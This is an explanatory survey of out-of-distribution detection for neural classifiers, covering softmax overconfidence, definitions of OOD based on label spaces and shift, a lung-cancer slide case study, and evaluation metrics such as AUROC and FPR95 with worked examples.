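# Out-of-distribution detection for classifiers: scores, thresholds and the decision between known and unknown inputs

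## Classifiers and inputs that belong to none of their classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs for which a machine-learning classifier has no correct label. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list of classes. Its developers choose the classes and train it on labeled examples of each. Inputs that come from the same source as those examples and have a true label on the list are in-distribution (ID). As most of the field uses the term, an input is out-of-distribution if its true label is not on the list. The classifier still gives such an input one of its labels, often with a high probability. A detector is an additional test meant to catch these inputs before anyone acts on the label.

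### From input to predicted class

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. For example, a network might sort photographs into cats and dogs, so that the number of classes, $K$, is two. The input $x$ is a grid of pixel values. Many layers of arithmetic turn this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, called the features and written $h(x)$. Training, rather than a person, determines what the features respond to, though some may end up tracking something like fur or the shape of an ear.

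The last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ also come from training. A logit can be any real number, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function converts the $K$ logits into $K$ probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

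The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the network outputs "cat".

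When the same network is given a photograph of an airplane, it still computes features and two logits, say 1.2 and −0.8. Softmax turns these into 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is again "cat". Neither logit is large, but softmax depends only on the gap between them, and logits of 11.2 and 9.2 would have given the same 0.88. The probabilities therefore don't preserve any information that the overall level of the logits might have carried about the airplane.

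The probabilities also cannot express "none of these", because they sum to one and so cannot both be low. An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 comes closest, but a blurred photograph of a cat or a dog can produce the same split, and in that case one of the two labels is right. Softmax estimates the probability of "cat" given that the picture shows a cat or a dog. A picture of an airplane does not meet that condition, and the probability does not indicate this.

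Training does not correct this, because every training picture shows a cat or a dog. Developers train the model as if all future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Developers could add a third class for everything else, as some methods do, but they would then need training pictures of everything else.

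The probabilities for an unfamiliar picture are often not close to an even split. In the two-class case, the last layer amounts to a flat boundary through the space of features, with cats on one side and dogs on the other. The probability depends on how far a point lies from that boundary, not on whether any training picture lies nearby. If we ignore the constants $b_k$, multiplying the airplane's features by ten would widen the gap between its logits from 2 to 20 and push its probability of "cat" above 0.99999999, which is higher than the probability for the actual cat.

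A classifier can be confident in its prediction for an input that belongs to none of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it misread fewer than 2% of the test digits. The average probability of its predicted digit was 91% for random noise and 92% for images of printed characters. The average was lower, at 86%, for the handwritten test digits it misread. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

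### What a detector is for

Classification errors do more harm when they are less obvious than an airplane labeled "cat". In a June 2026 announcement, Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network that tells African mammals apart and receives a picture of a jaguar, which lives in the Americas. The network may confidently return "leopard", and a user who does not know the animal has no reason to doubt that answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe classifiers as failing silently in such cases. They worried that a medical diagnostic model would remain highly confident on a case it should have flagged for a doctor.

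When a detector flags an input as unknown, the response depends on the application. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a food classifier can abstain when a user uploads a selfie. In their driving example, the car warns the driver and hands over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data. If no one can take over in time, the system needs an action that is safe whatever the object turns out to be, such as slowing down. In medicine, the case usually goes to a specialist, who would have reviewed it if there were no software.

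A detector that rejects every input never lets a wrong label through, but it is useless. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that handing cases to people saves time only if few cases are handed over. Each familiar input that a detector rejects by mistake takes up somebody's attention, so these mistakes have to be weighed against the wrong labels that get through.

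### Where the problem came from

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied this trade-off in machines that read characters and could refuse to read one. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most later work on rejection to him, along with the rule now called Chow's rule. Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. If the most likely character has probability $p$, accepting it has an expected loss of $1 - p$ and rejecting it has a loss of $\lambda$. The machine should therefore reject whenever $p$ is below $1 - \lambda$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8.

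Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct and the list of labels is complete. The list is incomplete when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a photograph of an airplane. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.88, above the cut-off of 0.8, it accepts that label. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where the model cannot separate the known classes, for instance because they overlap there. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. More pictures of cats and dogs will neither settle a photograph that could be either nor teach the classifier about airplanes. The ambiguous photograph requires better evidence about which known class is right, while the airplane requires some measure of how unfamiliar it is.

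Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addressed that second need for neural networks. Industrial users could not be sure that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation, and Bishop named novel inputs as an important source of its errors. He gave a quantitative way to assess how novel an input is and tried it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Statisticians had been looking for outliers for longer. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates "markedly" from the rest of its sample. As they note, this leaves open how to measure the deviation and how much of it counts as marked, both of which any detector has to settle.

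Several research communities worked on versions of the problem, mostly separately. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and does not identify an input's class. In open-set recognition, the system must label inputs from the classes it knows and reject the others. OOD detection for classifiers has the same aim, and Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem with different testing conventions.

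The survey dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when the paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, first posted in October 2016, appeared at a conference. They described the task for neural classifiers, proposed standard tests in vision, language and speech, and gave a first baseline, which uses the largest softmax probability as the score. They called the problem underexplored and hoped that others would beat the baseline.

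Much of the work that followed uses the same few image datasets:

- CIFAR-10 contains small color pictures in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures spread over 100 classes, which leaves fewer examples of each and makes classification harder.
- ImageNet-1K has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog.
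- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- Textures is a collection of images of patterns and surfaces, sorted by descriptions such as "striped" or "bubbly".

A common experiment trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 and measures how well a detector rejects pictures from SVHN. Airplanes are one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so the photograph that was out-of-distribution for the cat-and-dog network could be an ordinary input for this classifier.

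### A current use: lung cancer slides

In a hospital, the inputs that a classifier should reject may look very much like the ones it should accept, whereas house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, June 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied classifiers that read microscope slides of lung tumors and choose between two subtypes, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, so $K = 2$ again. Given a slide of healthy lung tissue, such a classifier will still name one of the two cancers.

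Their remedy, TRUECAM, is a wrapper, a set of components that developers add around a classifier. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the software cuts it into tiles. TRUECAM changes the network so that tiles that look different also get different features, which makes the network less likely to give unfamiliar tissue nearly the same features as familiar tissue. It discards tiles that don't indicate either subtype. Finally, it applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to produce a set of possible labels with a chosen chance of containing the true one. If the set for a patient contains both subtypes, the system abstains and a pathologist decides. With that chance set to 95%, the version built on Inception-v3, an older general-purpose image network, abstained on about 15 patients, and the number it misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4.

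Those abstentions deal with ambiguity. To test novel inputs, Zhang and colleagues collected 218 slides of normal tissue near tumors from the cancer-genome project that supplied the training slides. They mixed equal numbers of normal and cancer slides and left the OOD detector off. The prediction sets then contained the true label only 47.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. A result near half the target is expected, because half the slides showed no cancer and no set of cancer subtypes could be right for them. Conformal prediction's guarantee did not apply to this mixture, because it holds only when new cases resemble the held-out ones.

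With the detector on, the figure rose to 93.1%. For Inception-v3, the best score was one minus each tile's largest class probability, averaged over the slide. Higher values mean "more out-of-distribution", the reverse of the more common convention. The AUROC was 0.960, meaning that a randomly drawn normal slide scored higher than a randomly drawn cancer slide 96% of the time. To catch 98.0% of the normal slides, however, the detector also had to reject 13.1% of the in-distribution slides, which the classifier could otherwise have handled.

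Newer networks, pretrained on large collections of pathology images, did better. Two of them, UNI and CONCH, reached AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993 with a different score, based on the network's estimated uncertainty. The probability-based score that had worked best for Inception-v3 reached only 0.854 with CONCH, so the best score can differ between networks.

Zhang and colleagues also caution that a threshold that catches nearly all the OOD slides in a test may do worse in a hospital, where slides of an unexpected kind can go undetected. TRUECAM enlarges its prediction sets to allow for OOD slides that the detector misses, but this makes it abstain more often. The team has tested the system only on stored slides, not yet in a working clinic, where pathologists would receive the rejected cases and could overrule the system on the rest.

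## What makes an input out-of-distribution: two label spaces

A slide of healthy lung tissue is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a classifier that tells two lung cancers apart, because neither label applies to it. The slide may still come from the same hospital as the training slides and look much like them. The usual definition of OOD is therefore based on labels rather than on how an input looks.

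### The list and everything outside it

Let $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ be the classifier's label space, its fixed list of $K$ classes. The OOD label space contains every other label:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}} = \{\, y : y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}} \,\}$$

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, uses CIFAR-10 as an example. $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ consists of the dataset's ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}}$ contains every other label, such as apple and mountain. An ideal system determines which space contains an input's true label, and names a class only if that space is $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$.

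The classifier only predicts labels in $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$, and the true label of an OOD input is outside that set. Every class prediction on an OOD input is therefore wrong, however well the classifier learns its ten classes.

Nobody can list $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}}$ in full, since it includes things that no one has photographed or invented yet. This makes it hard to test a detector fairly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, note that no one can randomly sample the concepts a classifier might be given, so they chose the classes for their OOD test set by hand. Because an experiment can cover only a finite part of the space, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}}$ as the labels in the test data minus those in $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$. How far a good result on apples and mountains carries over to other inputs is an open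 question.

OOD detection doesn't require class labels for the OOD data. It is enough to know that each image shows none of the $K$ classes, so unsorted images of apples and mountains are as useful as sorted ones. This holds even for methods that train on OOD images, including those that assign them all to one extra class. Someone still has to check that the OOD images show none of the $K$ classes, such as dogs. Class labels do help with diagnosis. Bitterwolf and colleagues sorted their OOD images into 64 classes to see which kinds a detector misses.

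### A blurred dog is still a dog

Inputs can also change while their correct labels stay on the list. A dog may be out of focus, badly lit or drawn in pencil, and "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define both in terms of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the labels that go with each input do not:

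$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

In semantic shift, the training and test data have no labels in common.

Other papers define semantic shift differently. The survey by Yang and colleagues requires only that the distribution of labels change, $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$. Read literally, that includes a test set with the same classes but different proportions of dogs and cats, which has no OOD inputs to detect. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in the labels given the inputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A detector that uses only the input could not detect such a change, because its scores would have the same distribution before and after. The requirement that the two label spaces share no labels comes closest to what OOD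 experiments do.

In practice the two shifts usually occur together. House numbers differ from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 in content, framing, background and color, and a detector could reject them for any of these differences. To separate the shifts better, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared 31,807 pictures of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, with pictures of known classes in unusual styles. They matched the two groups for distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K picture. The newer detectors were more sensitive to a known class in a new style than to a new class. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but lowered the rank of its score by 38.4% with one detector and 39.6% with another.

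Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They learned to split the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, into one half for what a picture shows and another for how it looks. They measured semantic shift as the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture in the first half, and covariate shift as the same distance in the second. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, while covariate shift made little difference.

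The disagreement comes partly from the test pictures. Long and colleagues ran this experiment on ImageNet-21K, where most pictures are ordinary photographs much like those in ImageNet-1K. When they generated pictures in drastic styles such as papercut, many detectors treated the style as a sign that a picture was OOD. Ordinary variation between photographs seems to matter less than a change of medium, although the ostrich example suggests that a mild change can sometimes be enough.

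### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) requires a detector to accept covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as a blurred dog, as in-distribution (ID) and to separate them from images of new classes. Earlier tests either left these shifted images out or counted them as OOD. For example, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST should accept the house numbers of SVHN, because they are digits too. The same images are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no digit classes.

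Current detectors have difficulty when images of known classes differ from the training images. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet-1K classifier with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score. Its AUROC on the more difficult OOD sets was 76.02%, but it fell to 60.79% after they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID data. Most other detectors also lost more than 10%.

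Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would never call a blurred dog something new, and that rejecting it discards a prediction that may well be right. But adding the altered pictures to the ID set lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.18% to 54.35%, so the classifier would have mislabeled almost half the images that a perfect full-spectrum detector accepted.

For some applications, Yang and colleagues recommend more caution in their survey. They extend the definition of OOD to inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Their examples include game-playing systems that should act only in the environment they trained in, and medical classifiers that should refuse anything that deviates from their training data. By contrast, the full-spectrum benchmark, by three of the same four researchers, requires a COVID-19 classifier trained on chest X-rays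 from one source to accept X-rays from other hospitals. The better policy probably depends on whether anyone has checked the classifier's accuracy on those hospitals' machines. The benchmark also counts CT scans from COVID-19 datasets as OOD, although "infected" is arguably a correct label for some of them.

### A formal definition and its limits

Zhang and colleagues could find no mathematical definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they proposed one. It compares two distributions over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of such pairs with

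$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

A probability smaller than every positive number is zero. If we let $\delta$ approach 1 and join the resulting regions, we get a single region that contains all of the OOD probability and none of the ID probability. The condition therefore means that the two distributions do not overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because a car paired with the label "car" has zero density in the animal distribution.

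This works well for cars and animals but creates a difficulty for violins and violas. Suppose "violin" is on the classifier's list and "viola" is not. The definition concerns pairs, so if $R$ is all pairs with the label "viola", the condition holds however similar the pictures are. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe the two instruments as virtually indistinguishable unless they are side by side. The detector receives only the picture, so a distribution can satisfy the definition even though no detector could reliably recognize its members.

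The formal definition can also count an input as OOD when its label is known, as with sketches of dogs. If the training distribution contains only photographs, the region of all sketches contains all of the new data and none of the old, so the sketches are OOD under the formal definition. Zhang and colleagues treat them as in-distribution in their full-spectrum tests because "dog" is one of the training labels. For image classification, they go by the label spaces, which do not always agree with the formal definition.

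A dataset also either meets the definition or fails it, with no degrees in between. If 1% of a supposed OOD dataset has exactly the distribution of the training data, a region with zero ID probability can hold at most 99% of the dataset, so the condition fails for any $\delta$ above 0.99. The definition is therefore a strict test for a whole dataset, but it doesn't determine whether a single picture is OOD.

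Zhang and colleagues then define the goal of detection as minimizing the open space risk, adapted from earlier work on open-set recognition. This is the OOD share of what the detector accepts, with equal weight on the two distributions:

$$\frac{\text{accepted OOD probability}}{\text{accepted OOD probability} + \text{accepted ID probability}}$$

If a CIFAR-10 detector accepted only images that are clearly ships, it would have zero risk even though it rejected every image from the other nine classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation must also consider the classifier's own task, and they measure detectors by AUROC and related metrics instead of risk.

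### Several objects, vague names

A picture can also have more than one true label. Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet-1K class, but "flying fox" is not. The picture would be OOD if only the main object counted, but it is not OOD under their rule because an OOD image must not contain an object from any ID class, even in the background.

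They defend the rule by showing what happens without it. A vision transformer, a relatively strong network, recognized the oranges with enough confidence to pass the detection threshold. A test that labels each picture by its main object would count this as a detection error. ResNet-50, an older network, predicted a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the detector to reject the picture, so the same test would count the result as correct. Many test sets use the main object because they inherit one label per picture from an older dataset. ID objects are common in these test sets.

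The rule is sound for choosing test pictures, since it doesn't penalize a network for a correct answer. But it may not settle what a detector should do in use. If someone photographs a flying fox and the picture also contains an orange, the label "orange" is correct but doesn't help them identify the bat.

Class names can also be vague. The ImageNet class for orangutans has four names: orangutan, orang, orangutang and *Pongo pygmaeus*. The last refers only to the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first three. Bitterwolf and colleagues admit a picture to their OOD set only if it fits none of a class's names, which excludes the Sumatran orangutan. They also left such unclear cases out when they counted ID objects in other people's OOD sets, so they treat the animal as neither ID nor OOD. By contrast, a northern elephant seal is clearly outside the class "sea lion", partly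 because sea lions have external ears and elephant seals do not.

Some class names include others, so a picture labeled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is an ImageNet-1K class. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, to remove every class above or below a known one. WordNet misses some of these relations, such as cattle being herbivores, so they also removed all classes of living things, then spent 20 hours choosing among the rest by hand.

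They also raise a case that dictionary definitions cannot resolve. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is OOD according to the list of training classes, but it would fall on the animal side of the learned boundary.

Long and colleagues see such cases as a version of the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They propose measuring how far an input has shifted instead of arguing over whether it is OOD. This helps compare detectors because it shows whether they fail only on borderline cases. But the distance depends on what CLIP represents, and a deployed system must still accept or reject each image.

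### Defining OOD by the classifier's mistakes

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) suggest that a monitor should reject inputs the classifier gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope, rather than deciding whether inputs are OOD. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. There was no obvious step at which the pictures became OOD, and in the brightest ones it is debatable whether a picture of a dog still counts as one.

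Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, adopt the same criterion. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, the right decision is to accept if $f(x) = y$ and to reject otherwise. They compare this with older approaches, including one that rejects all covariate-shifted inputs. For the cat-and-dog network, the policies differ as follows:

| Input and predicted label | Full-spectrum rule | Reject every shift | Reject every mistake |
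|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, "cat" | accept | accept | reject |
| Sketch of a dog, "dog" | accept | reject | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, "cat" | accept | reject | reject |
| Photograph of an airplane, either label | reject | reject | reject |

All three policies reject the airplane, because any label the network predicts for it is wrong, but they differ on inputs from known classes. Averly and Chao point out that accepting every sketch would be right if the classifier labeled them all correctly, and that rejecting every sketch would be right if it mislabeled them all. Real classifiers label some sketches correctly and mislabel others.

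The mistake-based definition has a strong case when the goal is to decide whether to act on a prediction. The standard ImageNet-1K classifier in OpenOOD mislabels about 24% of ordinary test pictures, and a perfect detector of new classes would accept them all. Anyone with labeled test data can also compute which predictions are wrong without agreeing on where the training distribution ends.

A drawback of this definition is that an input's status depends on the model. Retraining the network can change the status of a sketch, so the correct decisions for a test set have to be worked out again for each classifier. The definition also merges two problems that need different remedies. As Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note, developers may want to find new classes so they can collect data on them and extend the classifier, and misclassified images of known classes don't help with that. Averly and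 Chao themselves found that the best detector for new classes was not consistently the best for misclassified images of known ones. This is a good reason to report the two results separately, even for a system whose users only care whether the label is right.

Other proposals bring in the model in different ways. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) bases its definition on the joint distribution of inputs and the model's predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe an input for which the network's internal features lack the content that its output layer relies on. Such an input may look normal and still produce a confident output. A monitor could look for this missing content without knowing the right answer, which it would need to identify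 a mistake.

### Neighboring tasks

Open-set recognition has the same aim as OOD detection, but its tests usually split a single dataset, for example by treating six of the ten MNIST digits as known classes and the other four as unknown. OOD tests typically use a second dataset for the unknown inputs. Anomaly detection treats all normal inputs as one group and often has to catch covariate shift, such as a scratch on a part in factory inspection. Misclassification detection looks for wrong predictions among ID inputs only.

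Surveys differ on how separate these tasks are. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "open-set recognition" only for new classes within the same domain and "OOD detection" for any unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both fields' standard tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's, which suggests that the distinction matters little when choosing a method.

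Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection, at least for models like CLIP that connect images with text. They counted 13 papers on OOD detection with such models at leading venues up to June 2024, and none on open-set recognition. Part of this shift is a change of name, because the OOD papers had adopted open-set recognition's practice of splitting one dataset. Research on industrial anomaly detection remained active, while work on detecting new classes without classifying the known ones had become inactive, partly because scores on common datasets had reached about 99%.

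CLIP has changed the definition of OOD as well. Its training set contains so many captioned pictures that it probably covers most things a user could show the model, so it makes little sense to ask whether an input is foreign to that data. Miyai and colleagues instead call an input OOD if it matches none of the class names the user supplies. Deleting "cat" from the list makes every picture of a cat OOD, even though the network hasn't changed.

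## The detector as a threshold test on a score

Whichever definition of OOD developers adopt, nearly all detectors decide by computing a single number, the score $S(x)$, and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold $\gamma$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \gamma, \quad \text{otherwise reject it as OOD}$$

A higher score means that the input looks more like the classifier's training data. The largest softmax probability is one such score.

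Some papers reverse the scale. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues use a score that measures "OOD-ness" and reject an input when its score reaches the threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) negates the largest softmax probability so that higher values mean "more OOD". Negating a score converts one convention into the other.

### Two errors and a small example

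A detector can make two kinds of error: it can accept an OOD input or reject an ID input. Suppose someone tests a detector on ten ID pictures and five OOD pictures and gets these scores:

- ID: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55
- OOD: 0.96, 0.94, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50

No threshold separates the two groups, because two of the OOD pictures score higher than most of the ID pictures. Lowering the threshold lets in more of both:

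| Threshold γ | ID pictures accepted | OOD pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 80% |

If ID is the positive class, the share of ID inputs accepted is the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of OOD inputs accepted is the false positive rate (FPR). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. A perfect detector's curve passes through the corner where it accepts all ID inputs and no OOD inputs. If a detector assigns scores at random, its curve follows the diagonal.

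The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The example has 10 ID pictures and 5 OOD pictures, which form 50 pairs. The three highest-scoring ID pictures each score above all five OOD pictures. The next one scores above four, the four after that score above three each, and the last two score above two and one, respectively. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 15 + 4 + 12 + 2 + 1 = 34 pairs, so the AUROC is 34/50 = 0.68.

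The AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only ten ID pictures, the detector has to accept all ten to reach at least 95%, so the threshold is 0.55 and FPR95 is 80%.

Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the detector's usefulness does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector performs as in the example, with a threshold of 0.80, it rejects 60 of the OOD inputs and 1,980 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only about 3% of the rejected inputs are OOD, so a person who reviews them will mostly see ordinary pictures.

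The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does take this proportion into account. With ID as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is another name for the TPR. The AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. In the example it is about 0.83. If OOD is the positive class instead, precision is the share of *rejected* inputs that are OOD, and the AUPR is about 0.62. Random scores would give roughly the positive class's share of the test set, which is 0.67 for ID and 0.33 for OOD. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of ID and OOD inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs and counted OOD as positive, so chance level in their tests is about 0.17.

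### Which class is positive

The meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR" also depends on which class is treated as positive. In the example, if ID is the positive class, accepting 80% of the ID pictures also lets in 40% of the OOD pictures, so the FPR at 80% TPR is 40%. If OOD is the positive class, catching 80% of the OOD pictures requires a threshold of 0.95, which rejects 60% of the ID pictures, so the same detector's FPR at 80% TPR is 60%.

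Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treat ID as positive, so their false-positive rates give the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive and define the false-positive rate as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) also treat OOD as positive, in line with the general habit in machine learning of calling the unusual class positive. The share of cancer slides that TRUECAM's detector rejected is likewise a false-positive rate with OOD as positive.

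This makes some published numbers look more comparable than they are. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored by its largest softmax probability, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a mean FPR of 53.01% at 95% TPR, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%. Both teams used the same type of network, but their OOD images differed, which may explain part of the gap. Even on the same images, one figure would measure the share of OOD inputs accepted and the other the share of ID inputs rejected.

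The AUROC is the same under both conventions as long as the sign of the score changes along with the positive class. Changing only one of them turns an AUROC of 0.68 into 0.32.

### Scores that rank inputs in the same order

Squaring every score in the example changes all the values but not their order. The ID picture still scores higher in the same 34 pairs, so the AUROC stays at 0.68. A threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.64 and accepts the same pictures.

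Squaring positive numbers is a strictly increasing transformation, a function $\varphi$ for which $\varphi(a) > \varphi(b)$ whenever $a > b$. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that such a transformation never changes the AUROC or the FPR at a fixed TPR, whatever the distributions. The AUROC depends only on which of two inputs scores higher and whether they tie, and the transformation preserves both. A threshold of $\varphi(\gamma)$ on the new score accepts the same inputs as a threshold of $\gamma$ on the old one, so the achievable error rates stay the same, and therefore so does the AUPR.

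Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse: if two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, then one is a strictly increasing function of the other. They call such scores equivalent. To see why the converse holds, let the ID distribution consist of a single input $x$ and the OOD distribution of a single input $z$. The AUROC is 1 if $x$ scores higher, 0 if $z$ does, and 0.5 if they tie, so two scores that agree on every such pair must rank all inputs in the same order. Equal AUROCs on one test set are much weaker evidence of equivalence, since two scores can have the same AUROC while ordering different pairs correctly.

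The transformation must be *strictly* increasing. If we replace every score above 0.90 in the example with 0.90, six ID pictures and two OOD pictures tie, and the AUROC drops to 0.66. Softmax probabilities can also tie when the software stores too few digits and rounds several values to exactly 1.

We can use equivalence to compare formulas that look unrelated. For example, a probability and its logarithm are equivalent scores, so developers can use whichever is easier to compute. However, equivalent scores aren't interchangeable when the number itself matters. If an input's score of 0.9 is the correct probability that it is ID, squaring all the scores keeps the ranking but changes this one to 0.81, which is no longer that probability.

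### The best score when both distributions are known

Suppose we knew exactly how likely every input is under the ID distribution, $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and under the OOD distribution, $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$. Let $\pi$ be the share of ID inputs among everything the system receives. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input $x$ is ID, called the posterior:

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{ID})}{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{ID}) + (1-\pi) \, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}$$

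Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\pi \, p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ turns this into

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}$$

The quantity $r(x)$ is the likelihood ratio. For any $\pi$ between 0 and 1, the posterior increases with the ratio, so the two are equivalent scores. If OOD inputs become more common, every posterior falls but the ranking stays the same.

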